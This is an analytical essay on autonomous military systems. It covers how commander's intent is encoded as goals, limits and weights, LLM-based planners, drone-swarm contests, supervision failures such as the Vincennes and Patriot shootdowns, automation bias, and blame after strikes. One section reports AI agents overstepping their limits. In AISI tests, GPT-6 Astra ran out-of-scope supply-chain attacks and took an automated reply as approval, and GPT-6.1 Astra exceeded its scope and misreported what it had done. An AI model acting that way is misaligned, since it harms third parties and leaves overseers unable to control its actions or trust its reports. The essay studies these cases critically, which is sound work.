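| What the operator intended | His orders, his messages and a recording of what his screen showed |
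| Whether the captain had effective control | The drone's limits, a log of radio contact and tests of the off switch |
| Whether she knew, or should have known, of the danger | Dated test results and warnings, her training record and reports of earlier errors |
| Whether the drone had changed since its tests | A list of software updates and the people who approved them |
| Whether she took reasonable measures | Her requests for repairs, changes to the drone's limits and decisions to ground it |
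| Whether her failure led to the deaths | Simulations of the strike with and without the measure she failed to take |

Buchan and Tsagourias expect commanders to make sure that someone has tested the weapon and that they understand its limits well enough to intervene. They do not expect commanders to test every line of code, which would be close to impossible. For this drone, testers should remove the target, cut the radio and place objects that look like launchers in the search area. They should report the results separately for each kind of terrain, so that a captain does not mistake an average for the risk on her own mission.

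After a fatal strike, investigators could load the original software and sensor recordings into a simulator. If the captain had failed to install an update, they could run the strike 100 times with the old software and 100 times with the new. If the drone attacked the lorry 90 times with the old version and five times with the new one, that would be good evidence that the update would have prevented the deaths. If it attacked 90 times with both, her failure to install the update probably made no difference. A drone that learns during missions would need to save a copy of its software at each launch, or investigators would be testing different software from the version that killed the farmers.

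The drone's log alone would not prove what the captain knew. Buchan and Tsagourias point out that a court cannot infer knowledge from reports that are unintelligible or too large to manage. The army should therefore keep a separate record of what information reached her and when, and have her sign a short list of the drone's known errors before she uses it. The list should stay with the drone when a new captain takes over. International tribunals have refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took command, and without the list the new captain could truthfully say that nobody had warned her about the pipes.

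## Whether machines keep to the purpose of an order when the plan fails

The drone that destroyed the farmers' lorry was still looking for a rocket launcher, as the captain had ordered. A machine can also fail its commander by switching to a plan that no longer serves the purpose of the order, even if it identifies everything around it correctly. Whether it does so depends partly on how people have put the order into a form software can follow.

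### A goal, limits and weights

Planning software usually needs a goal, some hard limits and a set of weights. The goal is the result to achieve, such as getting supplies to a field hospital. The software rejects any plan that breaks a hard limit, however good the plan is otherwise. Weights are numbers that determine how everything else is traded off, such as minutes of delay against litres of fuel. The software uses them to score the remaining plans and picks the best.

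Grant's letter gave Sherman a goal and very few limits, but didn't say how to weigh the goal against losses. Grant never wrote, for example, how many men it was worth losing to destroy a railway, because he expected Sherman to judge that from the purpose of the campaign. Planning software can't weigh losses against a goal until someone supplies a number or a method for working one out.

Ordinary speech often leaves it unclear whether an instruction is a strict limit or one consideration to weigh against others. An officer who says "keep away from the village" may mean that nobody may enter it at all, or only that nobody may enter without a good reason. A soldier can ask which is meant, or guess from what he knows of the officer, but a programmer has to choose one.

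Language models, AI systems that work with ordinary text, can take the order as a sentence, so nobody has to enter weights. A model that picks a route still trades time against danger, but the trade is harder to check beforehand because there is no number for an officer to look up.

### Two routes after a bridge falls

Suppose a driverless truck must reach a field hospital within 60 minutes, with an exposure (the estimated chance that the enemy detects it on the way) of at most 0.20. A bridge on the planned road falls, leaving two routes. Route A takes 55 minutes with an exposure of 0.30, and route B takes 75 minutes with an exposure of 0.10.

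If both limits are hard, the truck may take neither route and has to fall back on whatever default its order provides.

The army could instead let the software exceed the limits at a price:

cost = a × (minutes over 60) + b × (hundredths of exposure over 0.20)

Here a and b are the weights, and a route gets no penalty for a limit it stays within. If both weights are 1, route A has a penalty of 10 points because its exposure is 0.10 too high, and route B has a penalty of 15 because it is 15 minutes late, so the software picks A. If someone doubles the weight on exposure, A's penalty rises to 20 and the software picks B.

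| How the software scores the routes | Route A | Route B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on time and exposure | Breaks the exposure limit | Breaks the time limit | Neither |
| Both weights 1 | 10 | 15 | A |
| Exposure weight 1.5 | 15 | 15 | Tie |
| Exposure weight 2 | 20 | 15 | B |
| Both weights 1, counting all time and exposure, not just the excess | 55 + 30 = 85 | 75 + 10 = 85 | Tie |

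The roads and the enemy are the same in every row. Whoever set the weight to 1 instead of 2 made part of the decision to send the truck down the more exposed road, perhaps in an office a year earlier and without thinking about bridges. The commander made another part by sending the truck out with that weight, if someone had told her what it was.

The last row shows that the choice of route depends on the formula as well as the weights. Counting only the excess gives route B no credit for being safer than the limit requires. Small errors in the estimates can also change the choice. With both weights at 1, route A would have a penalty of 16 points if its real exposure were 0.36, and B would be the better choice.

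Few officers could say whether the weight should be 1 or 2, but officers could judge its consequences. If the estimates are right, 100 trips by route A would take 2,000 fewer minutes than 100 trips by route B, but would lead to about 30 detections instead of 10. Choosing A therefore means accepting one more detection for every 100 minutes saved. A commander can say whether she would accept that for a particular cargo, and engineers can use her answer to work out the weight.

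### Finding a new plan and keeping to the purpose

A machine can be good at replanning without keeping to the purpose of the order. After the bridge fell, it could find routes A and B quickly and still not choose between them as that purpose requires.

Suppose the truck is carrying blood for an operation that starts in an hour. The commander may well prefer route A, because late blood could be useless. If the truck is carrying spare tyres for next week, she would almost certainly prefer route B. The map, the limits and the danger are the same in both cases, so software with one fixed weight chooses the same route both times and gets one of the deliveries wrong.

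The purpose of an order can also disappear during the mission. If the hospital's staff and patients leave while the truck is on its way, the best new route leads to an empty building. A lieutenant who heard the news would turn back or follow the patients. Software that scores a plan only by whether the cargo arrives would count the delivery as a success. Philosophers who think judgement cannot be reduced to rules would expect such cases to keep arising, but an army can at least test for the ones it thinks of.

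### Copying the judgement of people the army trusts

One way to set the weights is to take them from people whose decisions the army already trusts. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has funded this approach since 2022 through a programme called In the Moment. The programme aims to build algorithms that decide as a trusted person would on difficult questions where experts disagree, such as which casualty to treat first.

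*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes test scenarios for medical triage. Each has some background, a question and several possible answers, which the researchers labelled as high or low in an attribute of the decision-maker. The model receives a target, such as high risk aversion, and has to pick the matching answer. The researchers chose six attributes from earlier studies and interviews with triage experts: risk aversion, focus on protocol, fairness, continuing care for existing patients, moral desert and utilitarianism. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tests models on high and low versions of all six, for a total of 12 targets.

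Changing a model's target can change whom it chooses to treat first. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. Without a target, the model chooses the thief because of his injuries. When the target is high moral desert, it chooses the other person because he has more "moral merit".

This is good evidence that people can steer such a model, but a model that adopts whatever profile it receives could also adopt an unlawful one. The First Geneva Convention lets medics set the order of treatment for wounded soldiers only on urgent medical grounds. An army that used this kind of system would therefore need a hard limit against ranking the wounded by merit.

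The triage scenarios are also easier than a failed plan because they supply the possible answers, while a machine at a fallen bridge has to find its own. And they mostly test one attribute at a time, while choosing between the two routes is hard because it means weighing speed against safety. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA funded under In the Moment, applies the method to people choosing insurance, who have no superior's intent to follow.

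A machine that perfectly copied a person's judgement could still depart from an order, as Mark Clark did when he turned towards Rome in May 1944.

### Language models that plan from a commander's intent

Other researchers have a language model write the plan from the commander's instructions. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) tested this at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory with two versions of GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. From the mission, the terrain, the position of every unit and excerpts from military doctrine, the model produced a plan within seconds. The researchers then tested the plan in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, where 16 friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective on the far side.

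For each version of their system, Goecks and Waytowich generated five plans and ran each of them ten times. The best version scored only 3.4% less on average than a human expert, even though the expert could redirect units throughout the game and the model gave each unit a single command at the start. But the model's plans lost more friendly units than the expert or the other AI methods did.

A plan can score well despite heavy losses because one friendly unit counts the same as one enemy unit. The scoring gave ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and each friendly unit that advanced across a bridge, and took away ten for each friendly unit lost or retreating across one. A plan that destroyed 12 enemy units and lost eight friendly ones would earn 40 points from the fighting, the same as a plan that destroyed nine and lost five, though many commanders would much prefer the second.

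Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the plans matched the commander's intent, citing the score and the model's compliance with two corrections. One correction was to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. Because this specified a method, following it shows obedience more than an understanding of purpose. The corrections also came before the battle, and every unit then kept to its first command until the end. The experiment therefore did not test what the model would do when a plan failed, although the researchers expect such systems to update plans during missions.

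Newer systems split planning into stages. In *IFPV* (2026), separate AI agents find paths, analyse the situation, write a plan and check it, and the system then tests the plan against a simulated enemy. In simulation, this improved mission success by 19.4% and cut average operational cost by 41.7% compared with a single language model that wrote the plan in one step. These gains are in competence, and although testing against a simulated enemy can expose a plan that will fail, it can't show that the first agent misread the commander, because a plan for the wrong purpose may still work.

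Armed forces have begun to try such planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Thunderforge, a system based on language models that American commands in the Indo-Pacific and Europe have piloted for war-gaming and drafting plans. The paper's benchmark measures legal risk and moral harm in models' military decisions. It helps to test whether models respect limits but is less useful for testing whether they keep to the purpose of an order.

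A model can also give different answers to the same order, in which case a successful rehearsal is a poor guide to the mission. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared the written advice of five models in simulated crises. All five gave inconsistent advice, and the differences went far beyond wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, though this ranking is out of date. The models were more consistent when they had to respond to a specific incident than when they had only a general description of the crisis. The researchers suggest that a specific incident leaves fewer reasonable options. If so, a narrow order should make a machine more predictable but leave it less discretion.

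Inconsistency is not always a fault, since two good lieutenants might take different roads to the same hospital and both serve the purpose of the order. A model could also be consistent and still choose badly, for example by delivering the tyres by the dangerous road every time.

### Swarms that take spoken orders

In January 2026, the Pentagon opened a competition worth up to $100 million for software that lets one operator direct many kinds of uncrewed vehicle. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations behind the contest, said that commanders should be able to specify effects, limits, timing and priorities in plain language, which is close to specifying a goal, limits and weights.

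In February, the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that at least two successful entries included an OpenAI model to turn a commander's spoken orders into digital instructions. The model would not operate the swarm or choose targets.

Even a translator with no other role can change an order, for example by recording a limit as a preference. The swarm may then follow its instructions exactly and still do what the commander had forbidden. Reading the instructions back in plain language would catch some errors, but only if the read-back includes what the swarm will do when it can't satisfy every instruction.

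The contest tests software live in increasingly difficult rounds, and companies that fail a round drop out. According to the department's November announcement, published in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), evaluators looked for software that lets operators easily task, manage and understand different kinds of machines. ExecutiveGov adds that they considered whether it reduced the operator's workload. An operator could find the software easy to use and still be wrong about what the swarm will do when its plan fails. The Pentagon says it will publish the results after the competition ends. Until then, there is little public evidence about how easy the software is to use or how well operators can predict what the swarm will do when a plan fails. TechRadar's *The Pentagon wants swarms of voice-controlled AI drones* cautions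 that swarming remains largely unproven in combat.

The British Army spent eight weeks experimenting with a swarm of eight drones, which operators command as a group, though apparently not by voice. Dstl, the British government's defence research laboratory, says its trials of two competing systems let the army judge how well each performed representative battlefield tasks. Its announcement gives no figures for their performance or for how closely the drones kept to the purpose of an order.

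Lockheed Martin claims, according to Mediafax's *Noul război*, that its defensive drones formed a barrier against an attacking swarm in a September exercise, and that the barrier kept working when some drones temporarily lost their connection. If so, the defensive drones are good at adapting their method. But their purpose stayed the same, so the exercise did not show what they would do if, say, some of the approaching aircraft turned out to be friendly.

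### AI agents that go beyond what they may do

The most detailed evidence from 2026 of machines exceeding their authority comes from general-purpose AI agents, which use language models to carry out long tasks on computers. In September, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on simulated security tests in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was supposed to work on certain systems and leave others alone. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside its scope. The figure was 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed such attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

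AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks, and it warns that the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. A separate AISI test was not meant to involve real targets, but in 10 of 122 runs of one security challenge, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions.

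Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two earlier models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A lieutenant would probably take the same answer as permission if it came from someone entitled to give it, but not if he suspected it was a recording. The evacuation vehicle treated even silence as permission. In each case the order needed to specify what counts as an answer.

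OpenAI reports more favourable results. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, since most coding tasks probably give a model little reason to leave its scope, while the security tests gave it one. The average rate can be low even when the rate in particular conditions is high, as it was for the drone over farmland. OpenAI also cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

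Later in September, OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to exceed its authorised scope without checking back, and sometimes misreported what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to keep an agent in scope while letting it push through obstacles. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) mentions that documents the new model produces follow users' directions more closely, which is a much easier test than stopping at a boundary that blocks the task.

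### How much of this applies to military machines

The rates from those tests do not apply to autonomous vehicles, so AISI's figure does not mean that a drone has a 29.2% chance of leaving its assigned area. The agents tested could write code, send messages and invent identities, whereas the truck at the bridge chooses among routes. The truck's makers can also add a separate check, like Arkin's governor, that stops it at a forbidden boundary.

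Jain's difficulty is more relevant because commanders also want both persistence and restraint, such as a truck that gets past a fallen tree but stops at the edge of a village. Rewarding a system for finishing its missions may teach it to treat limits as further obstacles to overcome, and GPT-6.1 Astra seems to have become more persistent and less restrained at the same time. OpenAI had yet to investigate why, so this doesn't prove that military systems have the same problem, but it is a reason to test them for it.

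The evidence applies most directly where armed forces use language models, as in Thunderforge or the translators in the swarm contest. Even there, much depends on what the model can do without human approval. A planning model whose drafts go to a staff officer can propose an attack outside its authority, but the officer can refuse it. The same model connected directly to a swarm could carry out the attack.

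Misreporting may be a more serious problem for a commander than a machine exceeding its scope. If the machine reports the deviation accurately, she can correct the machine and explain the deviation to her superiors. If the report is wrong, she may send the machine out again believing that it obeyed. The army should therefore compare a machine's account of its mission with a separate record, such as position data that the machine's software cannot edit.

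### What nobody has tested

Published tests have measured scores, casualties, cost and obedience to corrections. No published test appears to have given a military system an order with a stated purpose, made the original plan impossible, cut radio contact and then had officers judge the system's new plan against that purpose.

To test whether a machine follows the purpose of an order, testers could keep the map and the limits the same and change only the reason for the trip. If the cargo changes from tyres to blood, a machine that follows the purpose should change its route, while one that merely replans well will not. Testers could also reword the order without changing its purpose, and the route should then stay the same. In some runs the purpose should lapse halfway, as when the hospital moves. Officers should write down which choices they would accept before they see what the machine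 did, so that a plausible new plan doesn't persuade them.

A few successful test runs would not show that a machine reliably keeps to the purpose of an order. A machine that misjudged the purpose in 3% of missions would have about a 5% chance of passing 100 independent tests without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Ruling out a 1% failure rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 tests without a mistake, and a change to the software could require repeating them.

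Researchers would also need to know how often people misjudge the purpose of an order. Goecks and Waytowich compared their system with one expert game player, who did not have to interpret anyone else's intent under fire. Suppose that in 5% of tests a machine chose a route its commander would have rejected. That would be a strong reason not to deploy it if lieutenants did so in 1% of the same tests, but a much weaker one if they did so in 10%.

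## Whether supervision works and where blame falls

An army might accept a machine that misjudges 5% of its orders if a person watched it and caught the mistakes. To catch them, the supervisor needs accurate information, time to think about it and a way to stop the machine. Armed forces have supervised highly automated air defences for decades, and three mistaken shootdowns, one in 1988 and two in 2003, show how supervision can fail.

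### The USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

The cruiser's combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar and kept a recording. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared this recording with what the crew had reported at the time.

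| | What Aegis recorded | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending towards the ship |
| Speed | About 380 knots | Faster, and increasing |
| Identification signal | A code that civilian aircraft use | A military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

Fogarty thought that the operator who reported the military code had probably left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas, where it picked up a different aircraft on the ground. The ship's large screens didn't show height, so the crew had to compare successive figures on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

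The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. His ship was turning hard during the gun battle, and the aircraft had not answered radio warnings. Somebody called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgment. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, tracked the same aircraft and decided it was no threat.

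Fogarty found that the *Vincennes*'s Aegis system had correct data on the flight, but a crew that expected an attack misread it. He attributed this to stress and an unconscious distortion of the evidence. Writers often cite the case as an example of people trusting a computer too much, but his findings suggest almost the opposite. Rogers could not check every figure himself, so he was supervising his crew's reports of the data more than the system itself.

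Nobody was disciplined. Senior officers considered a letter of censure for the officer who coordinated the ship's air defence, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, decided against it. The Navy later gave Rogers a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting legal liability.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose software classifies the objects its radar detects. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft.

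The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. Patriot classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew fired in self-defence, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad. The Tornado had not answered Patriot's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a fault on board, and the battery lacked the communications to see what other units could see. The crew had about a minute to decide. The board thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

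On 2 April a Patriot battery mistook a U.S. Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre (2018) recounts that an officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently without meaning to order an attack. The system was in automatic mode, which attacks unless the crew intervenes, so making the launchers ready was enough to launch the missiles. In manual mode the crew would have had to start the attack themselves.

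The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, giving the system millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft. Even an error rate of one in 500,000 observations would be expected to produce several misidentifications. The panel recommended giving operators more control. No punishment of the crews became public.

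The Patriot crews believed a wrong classification, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* misread a correct one. Trusting the machine less would have been good advice in Kuwait but bad advice in the Gulf, and neither crew had time to find out whether it applied to them.

### Supervising a machine that can also replan

Aegis and Patriot could mislabel an aircraft, but they could not change their own task. Their supervisors had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was hostile, a fairly narrow question that other ships or radars could help answer. Someone supervising the casualty vehicle has to judge a whole plan. If the software displays three routes, she also needs to know whether it rejected a fourth and why.

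A commander's approval can also go out of date. Rogers approved an attack on one aircraft, and the missiles did not switch to another target. But a commander who approves a detour may find that the vehicle has changed its route again by the time she looks back at the screen. She then has to decide whether her approval covers the new route, and if nobody has settled this beforehand, the answer depends on the software's default.

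In other respects a replanning machine may be easier to supervise. A vehicle in front of a fallen tree can usually wait a few minutes, and its supervisor can look at a map or ask a soldier who knows the road. The Patriot crew had a minute and believed that waiting might kill them. A system's behavior while it waits for an answer therefore matters as much as its planning speed.

### Automation bias

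Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's output. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to miss a danger because the machine gave no warning. Recent experiments show that it can be strong even when people have good reason to be careful.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) had participants play a drone operator. They briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to identify one of them without its mark and decide whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their minds. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision. Their accuracy fell from about 70% before the robot responded to about 50% after. The participants were not soldiers and nobody was in danger, but the researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand to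 make them take the choice seriously.

Experience gives only partial protection against wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. The radiologists were doing their normal work and were not under fire.

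People can also err by rejecting good advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). Those with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore make an officer a worse supervisor than no course, though the study compared different people and did not follow anyone through training.

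An army may respond by adding reviewers. If three reviewers each independently miss 20% of a machine's errors, only 0.8% get past all three (0.2³ = 0.008). But if all three rely on the same record and that record is wrong, the share could remain close to 20%. A reviewer with a separate source of information is more useful than several who rely on the same one.

People may have too little time to check an AI system's recommendation. An opinion article in The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by an ally's AI system. Her legal officer has 30 seconds to advise her. The article proposes that the legal officer ask five questions, starting with whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI. That is the right first question, but the officer would have an average of only six seconds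 to ask and answer each one.

Real approval times are hard to establish. The same article discusses Lavender, a system that Israel used in Gaza. The magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that approvals took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military calls the magazine's figures baseless and says that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. An army could settle such a dispute about its own conduct by recording how long each reviewer spent and what the reviewer opened.

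### The moral crumple zone

When a supervisor fails to catch an error, other people have an interest in calling it the supervisor's error. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the nearest human operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control over what happened, and this protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

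The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard it can be to tell where blame belongs. A self-driving Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

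Vasquez was at fault, since watching the road was her job. But the investigators also criticised Uber for poor oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Uber had chosen to rely on one person's attention through hours in which almost nothing happened. Elish's idea is most useful here as a reason to keep investigating after finding a careless operator, though it doesn't show that the operator is innocent.

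The military cases fit the idea less neatly. Fogarty's report attributed the mistake on the *Vincennes* to the crew and said that Aegis had worked as designed, which protected the technology in Elish's sense. But the armed forces punished neither the people at the consoles nor the designers and senior officers, though the families received money.

A supervisor of autonomous vehicles could easily become a crumple zone, blamed for failures he had little power to prevent. Suppose one sergeant watches 12 vehicles, each of which sends him a new route to approve every four minutes. He has 20 seconds per request, without a break. If he approves a route that kills someone, the log will contain his name and the time of approval, but may not mention the officer who gave him 12 vehicles instead of three. An inquiry should determine how many of that day's bad routes a competent sergeant could have caught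 at that pace. If the answer is very few, most of the fault lies with whoever set his workload.

### How the public divides the blame

Surveys suggest that the public also blames people other than the nearest operator. In *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015), James Igoe Walsh asked Americans about military operations that went wrong. When the weapon was autonomous, they still held political and military leaders responsible, and they also held its designers and programmers responsible.

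Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, used Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in the United States, Japan and Germany were quite willing to hold the machine itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. People seem to blame machines even though Sparrow thinks doing so makes no sense, and he may be right. A commander could benefit if the public directs its anger at the machine, which cannot lose a job or stand trial.

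The two results are compatible, because people can blame a leader somewhat less and still blame her. How much less probably depends on the scenario. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019) described a strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child, with either a human pilot or an artificial agent deciding whether to launch it. Most participants thought that either should launch, but they blamed the two differently, apparently because they more readily saw the pilot than the machine as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision.

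Civilian research has examined a position closer to that of a supervisor. Awad and colleagues (2020) studied crashes in cars in which a human and a machine shared control. Their main finding was that people blame the driver more than the car when both make mistakes. This is evidence for part of Elish's fear, since a supervisor who fails to correct a machine is in much the same position as that driver.

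All of these studies measure what people say about short invented stories. They can help predict whom a parliament or a newspaper will pursue after a real death, but an inquiry can't use them to decide who was at fault.

### Delegating by rules, examples or goals

The person giving an order may also behave differently when it goes to a machine. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants rolled a die and were paid more for reporting higher numbers, so they could earn money by lying. Some reported the result themselves, while others had to let a machine report for them and could instruct it in one of three ways.

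| How people delegated | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Report the roll themselves | About 95% |
| Rules | Specify what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Examples | Choose a set of past reports for the machine to learn from | About half |
| A broad goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 12–16% |

Participants who gave the machine rules had to write down a lie to cheat, such as reporting a six after rolling a one. Those who used the dial could ask for profit and let the machine misreport the rolls. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make cheating easier because people don't have to explicitly tell the machine to cheat.

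Commander's intent is also a broad goal. An officer who tells the casualty vehicle to get through "whatever it takes" has not ordered it to enter the village, and can later say so truthfully. Human subordinates get orders like this too, but they can refuse. In further experiments, Köbis and colleagues had people write instructions in ordinary language for either a person or a language model. When the instructions called for outright cheating, the models usually complied, while most of the people did not. An officer who replaces a lieutenant with a machine may therefore lose someone who would have objected.

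The experiment's conditions were very different from those on a battlefield. The participants were anonymous, the sums were small and cheating hurt nobody they could see. They had no superior and expected no inquiry. Most importantly, the alternative to accuracy on the dial was profit, so turning it was close to choosing to cheat. An officer who orders an evacuation usually doesn't want the limits breached or hope to gain personally from a breach. The results apply to people who are tempted to use a machine's discretion as cover, and don't show that machines misunderstand honest orders.

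That temptation does exist in armies, where careers depend on completing missions. Köbis and colleagues also found that warnings to the models worked best when they prohibited the specific form of cheating, and that general appeals to ethics were less effective. A commander who wants the purpose of her order to be clear and her conduct defensible should therefore state both the goal and what the machine may not do to reach it. Researchers could test this more directly by having officers write orders for a simulated vehicle, with a bonus for speed and a village on its route.

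### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. American military investigators concluded early on that U.S. forces were probably responsible, but the administration has not directly accepted responsibility.

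The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Its reported findings come from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Several newspapers summarised Bloomberg's account in September. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By about 2017, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, walls and entrances separated it from the base, and images from the next year showed a football field and brightly painted structures. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

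AI helped prepare the attacks, but the available reporting does not establish that it decided to strike the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* describes how American planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, to help generate and prioritise targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed target and reportedly remained highly confident throughout that it was a military site.

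Officials told Bloomberg that over-reliance on AI contributed to the school strike. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign had said that people were to blame, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). Maven's exact contribution remains in dispute.

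The officials also cited haste and staff cuts. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped planners do in minutes much of the target-list work that had taken hours in earlier wars. Central Command had cut its team for reducing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one on the team reviewed the site.

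In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), the mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building, not at the base next door. It found no evidence of military use of the school. According to Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes*, the mission concluded that the United States had relied on insufficiently checked intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there, and had gone beyond negligence by "acting recklessly". The mission's findings are not binding, and the White House dismissed the UN council that had commissioned it. President Trump had said in June that nobody intentionally attacked a girls' school.

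According to The Straits Times' sources, Pentagon officials were planning in October to withhold the internal report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, although the inquiry had been nearly complete for months. Officially, the inquiry was still under way. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress complained to the defence secretary of an "apparent lack of action and accountability", and both chambers considered provisions to force the report's release. The report appears to have still been unpublished in early December 2026.
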